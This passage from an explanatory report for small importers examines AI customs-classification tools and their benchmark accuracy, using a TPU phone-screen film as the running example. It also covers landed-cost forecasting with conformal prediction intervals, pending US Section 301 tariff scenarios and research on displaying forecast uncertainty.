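3. If a product fits two or more headings, the most specific one wins. For mixtures and sets where that doesn't work, the classifier uses the component that gives the product its essential character. If that fails too, the heading that comes last in numerical order applies.
4. A product that fits no heading goes with the goods it most resembles.
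5. Fitted cases and ordinary packaging usually follow the goods inside them.
6. The classifier repeats the process among the subheadings of the chosen heading.

The classifier adds the national digits last.

### Following the screen film through one system

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, describe a system that divides this work into six fixed stages, so that a reader can inspect the result of each one. The team includes staff of China's customs administration, and the system uses the Chinese tariff, which shares its first six digits with the American one. One of their examples is an online listing for 50 sheets of TPU "hydrogel film" for phones, which is nearly the same product as the Columbus firm's. The system handles it as follows:

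1. It turns the listing into facts: TPU, self-adhesive thin film, for protecting phone screens. It sets aside terms like "matte".
2. It searches the tariff by keyword and by meaning, and retrieves about 40 possible headings. They include 3919, 3920, 3926 and phone parts.
3. A language model compares the facts with the wording of the headings alone and keeps about ten.
4. The model reads the relevant notes, ranks the headings again and keeps three. It puts 3919 first because this heading names self-adhesive film, while 3926 is for plastic articles that no other heading names.
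5. It chooses subheading 3919.90, because the film is not in rolls 20 cm wide or less.
6. It gives its top three codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, the rules applied and quotations from the notes.

The listing comes from *HSCodeComp*, a public test set that Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) built from products on a large e-commerce platform. Their experts gave the film a different code, 3926.90. Zhang and colleagues write that a language model asked directly for a code will often choose 3926.90 too. They count this as a mistake because the model recognises the plastic but misses the more specific heading. The customs-trained expert who reviewed the disagreement for them also thought the rules supported 3919.90.

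Published customs rulings on similar products support a different classification. The closest is U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of plastic screen protectors from China* (2010), which concerned lightly adhesive plastic protectors for early iPhones. CBP rejected heading 3919 because the Explanatory Notes limit it to shapes that are "permanently tacky" at room temperature without wetting, and that stick firmly to a variety of surfaces when pressed on by hand. The protectors stuck only lightly, and only to a dust-free screen immediately after the backing was removed. CBP classified them under 3926.90 instead.

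In *The tariff classification of screen protector kits from China* (2011), U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied the same test to protectors that cling by static electricity and again chose 3926.90. *Information for ruling 600014679* (2026), from the UK tax authority HMRC, gives the same subheading for a plastic phone protector with an adhesive layer. HMRC lists "self-adhesive" among the product's keywords, but its published justification does not explain why 3919 does not apply. An importer with a similar film would learn the subheading from the ruling, but not what would change it.

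Other protective films do belong in 3919. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a laptop computer protection pack from Taiwan* (2009) puts adhesive covers for a laptop's hand rests and track pad there, after describing them as pressure-sensitive. Being removable doesn't seem to disqualify a product. The agency's *The tariff classification of acrylic sheets and self-adhesive acrylic sheets* (2026) uses 3919.90 for an adhesive sheet in a case about repositionable peel-and-stick wall coverings.

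In the United States, the film's code depends on how well it sticks. Zhang and colleagues do not mention this test when they describe the example. The listing, as they quote it, does not mention an adhesive, so the system's first stage seems to have inferred "self-adhesive" from the type of product, and every later stage relied on that inference. A Columbus owner who saw the first stage's list of facts could question that entry without consulting the tariff.

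For an ordinary phone protector, the rulings make 3926.90 a safer starting point than 3919.90, and the system's detailed answer, which cited rules, would have led the owner away from it. 3919.90 may still be right for some screen films, since a film with a strong enough adhesive could pass CBP's test, and US and UK rulings do not bind Chinese customs.

### What the choice costs

The ordinary duty rates barely differ. *The tariff classification of a smartphone case from China*, a ruling U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) issued on 12 May 2026, lists 5.3% for 3926.90.99, the US code for most miscellaneous plastic articles. CBP's 2009 laptop ruling lists 5.8% for 3919.90.50, and *TPU Self-Adhesive Protective Skins*, a page from the tariff-software vendor Wove, still listed that rate in June 2026. The duty on $6,000 of film would be $318 under 3926.90.99 and $348 under 3919.90.50, a difference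 of $30.

Extra duties on Chinese goods also depend on the code, so they can make the difference much larger. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied one extra-duty provision to adhesive nail decorations under 3919.90.50 (*The tariff classification of self-adhesive stickers from China*, 2023) and another to a plastic glove lining under 3926.90.99 (*The tariff classification of a glove component from China*, 2019).

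A second vendor page, Wove's *Flexible TPU Phone Screen Protector Film*, lists total rates for film from China of 40.8% under 3919.90.50 and 15.3% under 3926.90, which would be $2,448 and $918 on this shipment. Both totals are out of date, since they appear to include a 10% surcharge that ended on 24 July 2026, according to TariffLens' *3926.90* (2026). Because the surcharge is in both, it does not explain the gap.

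The same page gives 3921.90 as its first choice, but note 10 excludes shaped film from that heading. It lists the other two codes as alternatives, 3919.90.50 if the film is self-adhesive and 3926.90 if it is cut to fit particular phones. The Columbus film seems to meet both conditions, so the owner can't tell from the page which code applies, and $1,530 depends on the answer.

Choosing the code with the higher duty is not safe. The firm would overpay on every order and still be declaring a code it had no good reason to think was right.

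### Correct codes and grounded citations

Magesh and colleagues studied AI tools for legal research in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They separated correctness (whether an answer is right) from groundedness (whether the cited authority supports it). Zhang and colleagues report that the study found hallucinations in about 17% of Lexis+ AI's answers and about 33% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, although both products retrieve real legal documents before answering.

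A citation is grounded if its source exists and supports the claim attached to it, and a customs rationale can fail on either count. If the film had a strong adhesive, 3919.90 would be correct, but part of the six-stage system's reasoning would still be doubtful. The system relied on rule 3, under which the more specific heading applies. In a headquarters ruling on self-adhesive label material, U.S. Customs and Border Protection explained that rule 1 determines the classification when a single heading describes the product. Heading 3926 covers only *other* articles of plastics, so it should not apply to film that another heading already describes. The duty would be the same under either rule, but a broker would have reason to doubt the rest of the rationale.

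Omitted sources are harder for an owner to catch, because checking the sources a tool cites cannot reveal one that it left out. For a lightly adhesive film, for example, a tool could quote heading 3919 accurately and link to the official text. The owner would follow the link, find the words "self-adhesive" and "film", and feel reassured, even though the tool's rationale left out the Explanatory Note that defines how sticky the film has to be.

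A tool that settles the material too early can misclassify 3D-printer filament made of polylactic acid (PLA). A filament 1.75 mm thick belongs in heading 3916, which covers plastic monofilament more than 1 mm thick. Subheading 3907.70 looks like an exact match because it names polylactic acid, but heading 3907 is for plastics in primary forms, which a chapter note limits to liquids, powders, granules and similar forms. Zhang and colleagues use PLA filament to illustrate how language models go wrong without their system. Their own system made the same mistake on a filament in the test set, even though one of its stages is meant to read the notes.

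A tool can make such errors easier to spot by stating what the code requires and why it rejected the closest alternative. For the film, it could write: "We suggest 3926.90 because phone protectors usually have a light adhesive. If yours sticks firmly to many surfaces without wetting, 3919.90 may apply instead. Please test a sample." Likewise, if the tool stated that a code required powder or granules, the owner of a filament business would notice that it didn't fit.

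### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually score a tool by comparing its code with a reference code, digit by digit. Yang and colleagues at Alibaba's international e-commerce business used 632 product listings with the incomplete, untidy descriptions that real sellers write. Two experts coded each product independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The best system was an AI agent that combined GPT-5 with web search and product photos.

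In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) tested models on 200 CBP rulings and trained their own model, also called ATLAS, on some 18,000 others. Both researchers work for Flexify.AI, which sells a tariff tool.

| Test | System | Correct at six digits | Correct at ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 632 product listings (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5 with photos, no search | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Same listings (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5 agent with photos and search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
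| Same listings (Zhang and colleagues) | Six-stage system | 64.2% | Not tested |
| 200 CBP rulings (Yuvraj and Devarakonda) | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| 200 CBP rulings (Yuvraj and Devarakonda) | ATLAS | 57.5% | 40.0% |

For US duty, the eight-digit score matters most because those digits set the rate. The GPT-5 agent got them right for only 52.4% of products. Yang and colleagues put human experts' accuracy at 95% for the full ten digits.

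The six-stage system beat the GPT-5 agent by 12 products out of 632, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage is that a person can inspect each stage. It also gives three candidate codes, which helps a user who can choose between them. The reference code was among the three for 78.3% of products and missing for the rest.

Tests built on CBP rulings may overstate the tools' accuracy. Yuvraj and Devarakonda had a language model write each product description from the text of the ruling, which contains the facts CBP found important. A shop owner may not know that those facts matter. An older comparison with the same weakness, *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024), tested four services on 103 products from CBP rulings. Tarifflo got 91 of the ten-digit codes right, Avalara 82 and Zonos 45, while a World Customs Organization prototype got 13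 right at six digits. Judy's contact address is at Tarifflo, and Avalara's results came from human specialists with AI assistance. The rulings were also public, so a tool that searched them could have found the answers.

A high score can also come from testing against unreliable answers. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.6% at six digits for a small model trained on cargo descriptions from the port of Busan. The containers had no recorded codes, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate them and treated its answers as correct. The score therefore measures how often the small model agrees with Gemini. None of these five studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

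### How reliable the reference codes are

Expert-assigned codes can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the reference code at six digits. A language model assessed each disagreement, and an expert with customs training then confirmed or overruled its assessment. The expert found the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the reference code better supported in 34. In another 83, professionals could reasonably disagree, and in 13 the listing or the reference code was faulty.

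Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's corrected accuracy is about 85.8%, but their counts give 81.5%. The system matched the reference code on 406 of 632 products, and adding the 96 and the 13 brings the total to 515.

Even 81.5% is probably too high. The researchers reviewed only the cases where the system disagreed with the reference code, so the review could only raise the score. Any cases where both were wrong still counted as correct. The expert also saw the language model's opinion before deciding. The screen film is one of the 96 cases credited to the system, despite the CBP and HMRC rulings on similar products. If Zhang and colleagues are right about all 96, about 15% of the reference codes are wrong, but when Yang and colleagues had another senior expert recode a random tenth of the products, only 2% of the codes differed.

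For the 83 borderline products, one in eight, the customs-trained reviewer thought that competent professionals could choose different codes. These cases may matter more to an owner than the exact score, and a tool that shows one code with high confidence hides them. The six-stage system attaches a confidence score to each code, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether its high-confidence codes are right more often.

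### Checks that catch little

An owner might look up the code to see whether it exists. This catches invented codes, which were a problem for language models working from memory. Agents that can search invent far fewer codes, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the agents' errors were valid, current codes for the wrong product, which this check would miss. Kim and colleagues' method lets the model choose only digits that lead to an existing code, but their best model still disagreed with the reference on more than a quarter of the descriptions.

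Asking the tool again doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues ran an agent up to 16 times on each product and took the most common answer, but this barely improved accuracy. When they had the agent review its own reasoning, its score went from 42.7% to 42.6%. Some agents started with the right code and then switched to a wrong one. An owner who asks "are you sure?" may get a longer explanation, but not an independent check.

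A photo may be more useful, because it can show a material or surface that the description leaves out. Photos raised the GPT-5 agent's accuracy from 42.7% to 46.8%, but made almost no difference with three other models.

### Why experts' results may not carry over

The most direct evidence on explained customs codes comes from professionals. *Explainable product classification for customs* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, developed with the Korea Customs Service, that suggests six-digit codes and retrieves earlier rulings to explain them. Zhang and colleagues report that the right code was among the system's top three suggestions 93.9% of the time across 925 difficult subheadings. Lee and colleagues also tried the system with 32 customs experts and concluded that it could save officers considerable time and effort.

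A customs officer who sees three suggested codes and an earlier ruling can tell whether the ruling matches the product. For example, an officer would know that a ruling on laptop covers may not apply to a phone film with a weaker adhesive. A shop owner may see two adhesive plastic protectors and assume they are the same. The three suggestions are also less useful to someone who will probably take the first one. Saving experts time doesn't show that a tool helps beginners notice errors. Testing that would require giving owners recommendations that include some deliberately wrong codes.

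### What an owner can check

The owner can start by checking the facts the tool used, especially any it inferred. The most obvious one to check is the product's material. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of glass screen protectors from China* (2015) puts glass protectors in heading 7007, which does not cover plastics. A listing that calls a plastic film "9H glass feel" could mislead a tool, but the supplier's specification should show what the product is made of.

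A product's use can matter just as much. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of gaming screen protectors from China* (2021) classified a protector for a Nintendo Switch under heading 9504, with games consoles. If the Columbus firm added console protectors to its next order, it could not assume that the phone film's code would cover them.

The form in which goods arrive can also change the code. HMRC classified adhesive protective film in rolls under 3919.90 in *Information for ruling 600009255* (2023). On the same day, it classified a cut tablet protector with a silicone adhesive under 3926.90 in *Information for ruling 600009372* (2023). A firm that switched from importing finished protectors to importing rolls and cutting them in Columbus would need to check its code again.

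For the phone film, the owner can also test the adhesive by peeling off the backing, pressing the film by hand onto several materials, such as glass, painted metal and wood, and noting whether it holds firmly and stays tacky. The owner should also record whether the supplier includes a spray to wet the screen. The adhesive test does not settle a legal definition, but it gives a broker the fact on which CBP based its 2010 decision.

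When a tool cites a ruling, the owner can read its product description, which is usually in plain English, and compare the material, form, use and pack contents with their own product's. Several of the screen-protector packs in these rulings included a wiping cloth, and CBP classified each set by the protectors. The owner should also check the ruling's date and whether CBP has since changed or revoked it. The 2010 ruling uses the code 3926.90.9980, while the 2026 phone-case ruling uses 3926.90.9989 for goods with the same general description. The first eight digits match, but a firm that copied all ten from the older ruling might enter a code that no longer exists.

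Many products have no matching ruling. The experts in Yang and colleagues' study searched CBP's database for each product and very rarely found a related ruling. A tool that cites a ruling for everything it classifies therefore deserves some suspicion.

### Origin and price

The duty also depends on where the goods come from and what they are worth. Origin normally means the country where the goods were made, and shipping them through another port does not change it. When the work is split among several countries, US customs generally uses the last one where the materials were substantially transformed into a new product. If the Shenzhen supplier buys coated film from South Korea and only cuts and packs it, the origin may be uncertain. In *The tariff classification and country of origin for metallized, coated polyethylene terephthalate* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection had to decide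 both the code and the origin of a plastic film.

The owner can ask the supplier where each step takes place and keep the answer with the shipping papers. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Printed Shrink Film; U.S. Content; 9903.01.34, HTSUS* (2025), an importer supported its case with invoices, bills of lading, certificates of origin, packing lists and proof of payment. A small firm will have most of these already.

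The customs value usually starts from the price the importer paid or agreed to pay. The owner can compare the declared value with the invoice and the bank transfer, including any later payment or discount. US law also requires the importer to include some costs that are not on the invoice. If the Columbus firm had bought a $400 cutting die and given it to the factory for free, it would generally have to add that cost, which would raise the value of the first shipment to $6,400. A tool that reads only the invoice has no record of the die, so it must prompt the owner for that information.

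### When to ask a broker or the customs authority

A broker should decide any questions that remain once the facts are clear. For the film, these include whether the adhesive meets CBP's test, which extra duties apply, and what the full US code is. An unlicensed tool generally cannot recommend that code for an actual shipment. A broker should also look at goods with parts or processing from several countries, and at purchases from a related company, where the price may not reflect the market.

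If the code is still uncertain and the firm plans to reorder, it can ask CBP for a binding ruling, a written decision on how the agency will treat a specific product. CBP charges no fee, but the firm has to describe the product in detail and may need to send a sample. Once it has a ruling, the firm should include the ruling number or a copy of the ruling with the entry papers.

In its 2026 phone-case ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) warned that the decision applied only to the product and facts in the request, and that the importer would need a new ruling if they changed. If the Columbus firm's supplier switched to a stronger adhesive, for example, the firm's ruling might no longer cover the product it sells. The phone-case ruling also did not decide whether extra duties applied. A ruling that CBP issued to another company is good evidence of how the agency reads the tariff,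 but it does not guarantee the same treatment for a different film.

The European Union's equivalent is Binding Tariff Information. A firm applies to one member state's customs authority, and the decision is normally valid throughout the EU for three years. It binds the firm as well as customs, so a firm that dislikes the answer cannot simply declare another code. Britain's advance tariff rulings also last three years. A US ruling normally applies until CBP modifies or revokes it.

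CBP can answer simple requests quickly. It ruled on the Nintendo Switch protector nine days after the date of the importer's letter, on the 2026 phone case after 19 days, and on the 2010 iPhone protectors after 29. The Columbus film has to arrive within 35 days, so the firm should send its request before it places the order, while it can still change the price or choose a different film.

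## How should a cost forecast be shown?

The customs code gives the owner a duty rate, but the owner sets prices from the landed cost. Some parts of that cost are certain before the film leaves Shenzhen and others are not. A single total doesn't show which parts are certain, so the tool should show each cost separately, along with how certain it is and what could change it.

### Four kinds of cost

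The table shows a possible forecast for the film if it travels in the shared container. The forecast assumes that the film belongs under 3926.90.99 and that no exemption or older duty on Chinese goods applies. The freight, insurance, broker and examination figures are invented.

| Cost | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $6,000 | Fixed by the invoice |
| Insurance | $40 | Fixed quote |
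| Customs broker and bond | $210 | Fixed quote |
| Ordinary duty, 5.3% | $318 | Set by law |
| Section 301 duty, 12.5% | $750 | Set by law |
| Merchandise processing fee | $34 | Set by law |
| Harbor maintenance fee | $8 | Set by law |
| Freight to Columbus | $620 | Estimate, probably $480 to $760 |
| **Total** | **$7,980** | **Probably $7,840 to $8,120** |
| Customs examination and storage | $400 | Only if customs examines the shipment |

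The total comes to $3.99 a pack, or between $3.92 and $4.06 if the freight range is right. An owner who plans to sell the film for $9 can see that the uncertainty in freight hardly affects the margin.

The 12.5% duty dates from July 2026. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) used it to put duties on imports from 60 economies because it judged that they had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. USTR (2026) set the rate at 10% for some of these economies and 12.5% for most of the others, including China.

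The two fees are small, but a tool can easily get them wrong. The merchandise processing fee is 0.3464% of the goods' value, or about $21 here. However, formal entries have a minimum fee, which CBP adjusts each October and which was $33.58 in the year to September 2026. The harbor maintenance fee is 0.125% and applies only to ocean cargo, so the air option should not include it.

Even amounts set by law depend on the code, the value, the origin and the date of entry. The tool should state the condition next to the amount, for example "$318 if the code is 3926.90.99". A range around the duty would be misleading, because a wrong code puts the film at a different rate rather than a slightly higher or lower one. The duty also depends on the valuation method. US customs value generally excludes international freight and insurance, while the EU includes the cost of bringing goods to its border.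 A tool that used the EU method for the film could overstate the duty by up to $117.

The forecast should show the customs examination charge below the total. If an examination costs $400 and customs examines one shipment in 20, the expected cost is $20 per shipment, and the tool should use that figure to compare options. But the owner will owe either $400 or nothing for an examination, so the forecast should also say that there is a small chance of owing another $400.

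### Chargeable weight and surcharges

Freight estimates are often wrong because someone entered the wrong size or weight. The film's chargeable weight by air is its volumetric weight of about 200 kg (1.2 cubic metres × 167 kg per cubic metre), which is more than its actual weight of 180 kg.

If the $1,150 air quote is for 200 kg, the price is $5.75 a kilogram. A tool that used the actual weight would forecast $1,035, and the invoice would be $115 higher. The owner can also use the calculation to find a saving. If the supplier can pack the film into 1.08 cubic metres or less, the charge will be based on actual weight and the price will fall by the same $115. Express couriers commonly count a kilogram for every 5,000 cubic centimetres instead of every 6,000, which would make the film 240 kg. Shared ocean containers usually charge by the cubic metre or the tonne, whichever is more, so the film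 would be charged by volume and its weight wouldn't affect the price.

The same problem affects parcels the firm sends to its own customers, because an online shop has to quote a delivery price before anyone packs the order. PYMNTS's *AI Ends the Shipping Cost Guessing Game* (2026) reports that most retailers still rely on fixed rules, such as a default box size for each product, and that these rules fail when a customer orders an unusual mix of products. For these orders, the tool should show the box it assumed, because the person packing the order can quickly check it.

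Carriers add surcharges for things like fuel, busy seasons and home delivery. Some quotes include these surcharges, while others leave them to be charged at the rate in force on the day of shipment. A $620 quote that excludes the fuel surcharge costs more in the end than a $620 quote that includes it, so the tool should add any missing surcharge and mark it as an estimate.

### Delivery terms

The supplier's price depends on how the contract divides the costs. Most international sales use Incoterms, standard delivery terms from the International Chamber of Commerce. Under "free on board" (FOB), the supplier gets the goods onto the ship and the buyer pays for everything after that. Under "delivered at place" (DAP), the supplier pays the freight and the buyer pays the import duty. Under "delivered duty paid" (DDP), the supplier pays both.

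Suppose the $3 price is FOB, and another supplier offers the same film at $3.90 DDP. The second price is 30% higher, but the whole order would come to $7,800, which is $180 less than the forecast landed cost of the first offer. A tool that compares suppliers' prices without accounting for their delivery terms would recommend the wrong supplier.

A change in customs rules may end the cheaper offer, though. A DDP seller often acts as importer of record, and from 5 January 2027 CBP will generally bar foreign companies from that role unless they have passed its supply-chain security programme. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) predicts that the rule will sharply reduce DDP importing. The owner should ask who the importer of record will be. If the supplier's paperwork names the Columbus firm, the firm is liable for a declaration somebody else prepared.

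### How a prediction interval works

The freight line in the table has a range of $480 to $760. This is a prediction interval, meant to contain the actual outcome in a stated share of cases. Coverage is the share of outcomes that do fall inside their intervals. At 90% coverage, about nine in ten final invoices should fall inside their ranges.

A common way to produce such a range is split conformal prediction, which uses a tool's own past errors and works with any forecasting model. For the film it would go like this, with invented data:

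1. The developer builds the forecasting model from one group of past shipments.
2. The model forecasts the freight for 99 other shipments whose final invoices are known.
3. The tool works out how far each forecast was from the invoice, ignoring the direction.
4. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which is $140.
5. It subtracts $140 from the new forecast of $620 and adds $140 to it, which gives $480 to $760.

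The 99 past shipments and the new one make 100. If the new shipment is like the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st (smallest) to 100th, so there is a 90% chance that it ranks in the first 90 and is no larger than the 90th past error, $140. For *n* past shipments and a coverage of 1 − α, the tool takes the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than nine past shipments, that position does not exist for 90% coverage, so the method cannot give a range. A firm that imports once a month would wait about nine months for its first range, so in practice the tool has to use other customers' shipments too.

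The 90% is an average over all shipments, and it can hide large differences. If 70 of every 100 shipments are small parcels with 96% coverage and 30 are ocean shipments with 76%, the overall coverage is still 90%. The cost of shipping the Columbus owner's film would then fall outside its range about one time in four. A tool with enough data should calculate separate ranges for ocean, air and parcel shipments. The real coverage also depends on which 99 shipments happen to be used, and can be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

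An owner who is setting a budget may care only about the upper end. The tool can then sort the errors from the largest saving to the largest overrun and again take the 90th. If that is an overrun of $115, the tool can show the owner that the freight bill should be no more than $735 in 90% of cases. A single limit is easier to act on than a range, and it suits freight, where surprises tend to be extra charges rather than refunds.

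The tool should also tell the owner whether the range affects the choice. At the upper end, the shared container costs $760 plus an expected $100 for delay, and the total of $860 is $290 less than air. Even if the film also arrived five days late, which would cost the firm $300, the total would be $1,060, still less than air. The owner can book the container without a better forecast, although they may want to keep the extra $140 available.

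### When past shipments stop being a guide

All of this assumes that the new shipment is like the past ones, which may not be true when prices or rules change. If the ocean carrier adds a $90 surcharge after the 99th shipment, any invoice that would have been more than $50 above the forecast will now exceed $760, the top of the range. If 30 of the 99 past invoices were that far over, about 30% of new invoices will exceed the range, while the screen still shows 90% coverage.

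The tool can simply add a known surcharge to the forecast, which becomes $710, and move the range to $570 to $850. Unannounced or undecided charges are harder to handle. For example, the United States has suspended planned port fees on Chinese vessels until 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review. If the fees take effect and carriers pass them on, the tool won't be able to estimate the increase from past invoices. It should name the possible charge and its date beside the range, because widening the range would only hide the charge.

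### Pending tariffs need dated scenarios

The duty on the film is the clearest example of a cost that cannot be predicted from past shipments. Earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under an emergency-powers law. EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026) explains that a temporary 10% duty on goods from most countries then ran until 24 July, when the forced-labour duties replaced it. For Chinese goods, the rate rose from 10% to 12.5% overnight, which added $150 to the duty on a $6,000 shipment.

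On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed further duties on goods from 14 economies, including China, whose policies it said create excess manufacturing capacity and burden US commerce (USTR, 2026). The proposed rates run from 15% to 35%, but they would not be added in full to existing duties. Most Chinese goods would be charged up to 20%, less the forced-labour duty. *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (Torres Trade Law, 2026) calculates that the rate on goods now charged 12.5% would rise by up to 7.5 percentage points. If talks with China fail, USTR may instead charge up to 40% on all Chinese goods, which would add up to 27.5 percentage points.

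The extra duty depends on two product lists. It would be zero for goods in Annex B and up to 10% for goods in Annex A, but lawyers disagree about what "up to 10%" means. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) subtracts the forced-labour duty from the 10%, so goods already charged 12.5% would incur no further duty. Torres Trade Law finds no such reduction in the proposal. On that reading, the total duty would be higher for the supposedly favoured Annex A goods (22.5%) than for goods on neither list (20%). Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) notes that none of the notices gives a formula or example for subtracting existing duties.

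A tool could show the film's position in early December 2026 like this:

| Scenario | Extra duty on $6,000 | Landed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duties stay as they are | None | $7,980 |
| Proposal adopted, film in Annex B | None | $7,980 |
| Proposal adopted, film in Annex A only | $0 or up to $600, depending on the reading | $7,980 to $8,580 |
| Proposal adopted, film in neither annex | Up to $450 | Up to $8,430 |
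| Talks fail and the 40% rate applies | Up to $1,650 | Up to $9,630 |

A single interval from $7,980 to $9,630 would include all these figures, but it would make $8,800 look likely, though no scenario centres on it. It would also need a coverage figure, and nobody has 99 earlier decisions of this kind to calculate one from. With scenarios, the owner can look up the film's code in the annexes, or ask a broker to, and cross out most of the rows.

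Each scenario needs a date because the duty normally depends on when the goods enter the country, not when the firm orders them. Comments on the proposal are due by 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. USTR has not set a date for the duties, as Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) says they could start as early as January. The investigations have a statutory deadline in March, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied! This Week in International Trade* (2026).

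The forced-labour duties show how little warning an importer may get. Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026) reports that hearings began on 7 July, USTR issued its decision on 23 July, and the duties took effect one minute after midnight. Goods already on their final leg to the United States had a grace period, but only until 28 July, according to the law firm Wiley's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 US Trading Partners* (2026), so a container still two weeks from port missed it. The next decision may take longer, because USTR had reason to hurry in July before the temporary 10% duty expired.

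Suppose the film is due to leave Shenzhen on 18 January. It would clear customs around 26 January by air, or around 17 February by sea. If USTR repeats its July timetable, the new duties would start on about 11 February, between the two dates. An extra $450 would then apply only to the sea shipment, making it $20 more expensive than air instead of $430 cheaper. No error within the freight range could make sea the more expensive option. The owner would have to be about 96% sure of the $450 duty for air to be the cheaper choice, but only 26% sure of the $1,650 one. Nobody can estimate the actual probabilities from data, but the owner can still judge whether a one-in-four chance of the 40% rate by mid-February seems plausible.

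The proposed rates can also change before they become law. Mondaq's *USTR Announces Proposed Tariff Rates Under Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* lists India, Honduras, Jordan, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago among the economies USTR first proposed to charge 12.5%. All five ended up at 10%, while China's rate did not change. Michelle Schulz, a trade lawyer in Dallas, told Texas Public Radio in *Trump administration proposes new round of tariffs* that she expects the November proposal to go through. Her view is worth showing to an owner as one lawyer's expectation, but a tool should not turn it into a percentage chance.

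Landed-cost tools update their rates quickly. Dutify's *Trade Update* (2026) announced support for the forced-labour duties on the day they started, and told customers that calculations from 24 July onward would use them. That wording suggests the rate depends on the date of the calculation. If so, a quote made on 20 July for film arriving in August could have left out the forced-labour duty, even though USTR had proposed it seven weeks earlier. A tool should ask for the expected entry date, show which law it applied and when it last checked that law, and link to the official notice, because summaries can mislead. In Steptoe's article, for example, the introduction describes the new duties as stacking on the forced-labour ones, while the body correctly describes them as net of those duties.

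### How people decide with ranges and dots

Experiments mostly show that including uncertainty makes a forecast clearer to lay people, although the result depends on the format. Developers sometimes leave uncertainty out because they expect it to confuse people.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked participants to act as the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. People who also saw the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with the uncertainty gave the best results. Most shipping tools give advice without the uncertainty.

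Readers can misinterpret a cost range. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that 80% intervals for temperature helped non-experts, but when the researchers drew the interval as a picture, some participants took its ends for the daytime high and the night-time low. An owner could similarly take "$480 to $760" for the prices of a basic and a premium service. A short label such as "nine in ten bills for shipments like this fall in this range" would make that mistake less likely.

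The range also has to describe one shipment, not the average. Using thousands of past shipments, a tool might estimate the average freight bill at between $612 and $628, but the next bill could still be $760. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) compared similar displays of a treatment's effect. Participants who saw the narrow interval for the average overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment than those who saw the range of individual outcomes.

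A quantile dot plot avoids some of these problems by showing probabilities as dots that the owner can count. Each dot stands for an equally likely outcome. If a plot of the film's freight bill has 20 dots and four lie above $700, the chance of paying more than $700 is four in 20. The owner can check any budget this way, while a 90% range shows the chance of exceeding only the two amounts at its ends.

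Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested these plots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned more for better decisions. Some saw only a single predicted arrival time, and others saw the uncertainty in words or as a chart. With a plot of 50 dots, people's expected earnings were 97% of the best possible. This was five percentage points more than with the single prediction, and their decisions were more consistent. A curve of cumulative probability worked nearly as well. Text did worse, and how well it worked depended on which probability the researchers stated.

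Five percentage points is a modest gain, and the participants had more practice than an owner who imports once a month would get. Deciding when to catch a bus is also more like planning for a delivery deadline than estimating a freight bill. The dots may therefore help most with the container's arrival date, since missing day 35 has a cost, and least with the freight price, since no plausible price would change the choice.

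Newer experiments test conformal prediction directly, mostly with sets of possible answers. For a customs code, the set would contain every code that the tool cannot rule out at the stated coverage. It might contain one code for a simple product and four for a difficult one, so users can judge from its size how uncertain the prediction is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage.

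Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. For easy images, the sets were no better than showing the AI's top answer or top few answers, and were sometimes worse. They helped somewhat with images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were small.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) explains why the results might vary. With a coverage guarantee, people know how often the set contains the right answer, but not which answer in it is most likely or how serious a mistake would be, and they need both to decide. The film's freight range had the same limitation, and it became useful only once the tool had compared its upper end with the price of air freight. None of these experiments used freight bills or small-business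 owners, so the evidence for any particular display in a shipping tool is still indirect.

### Checking forecasts against invoices

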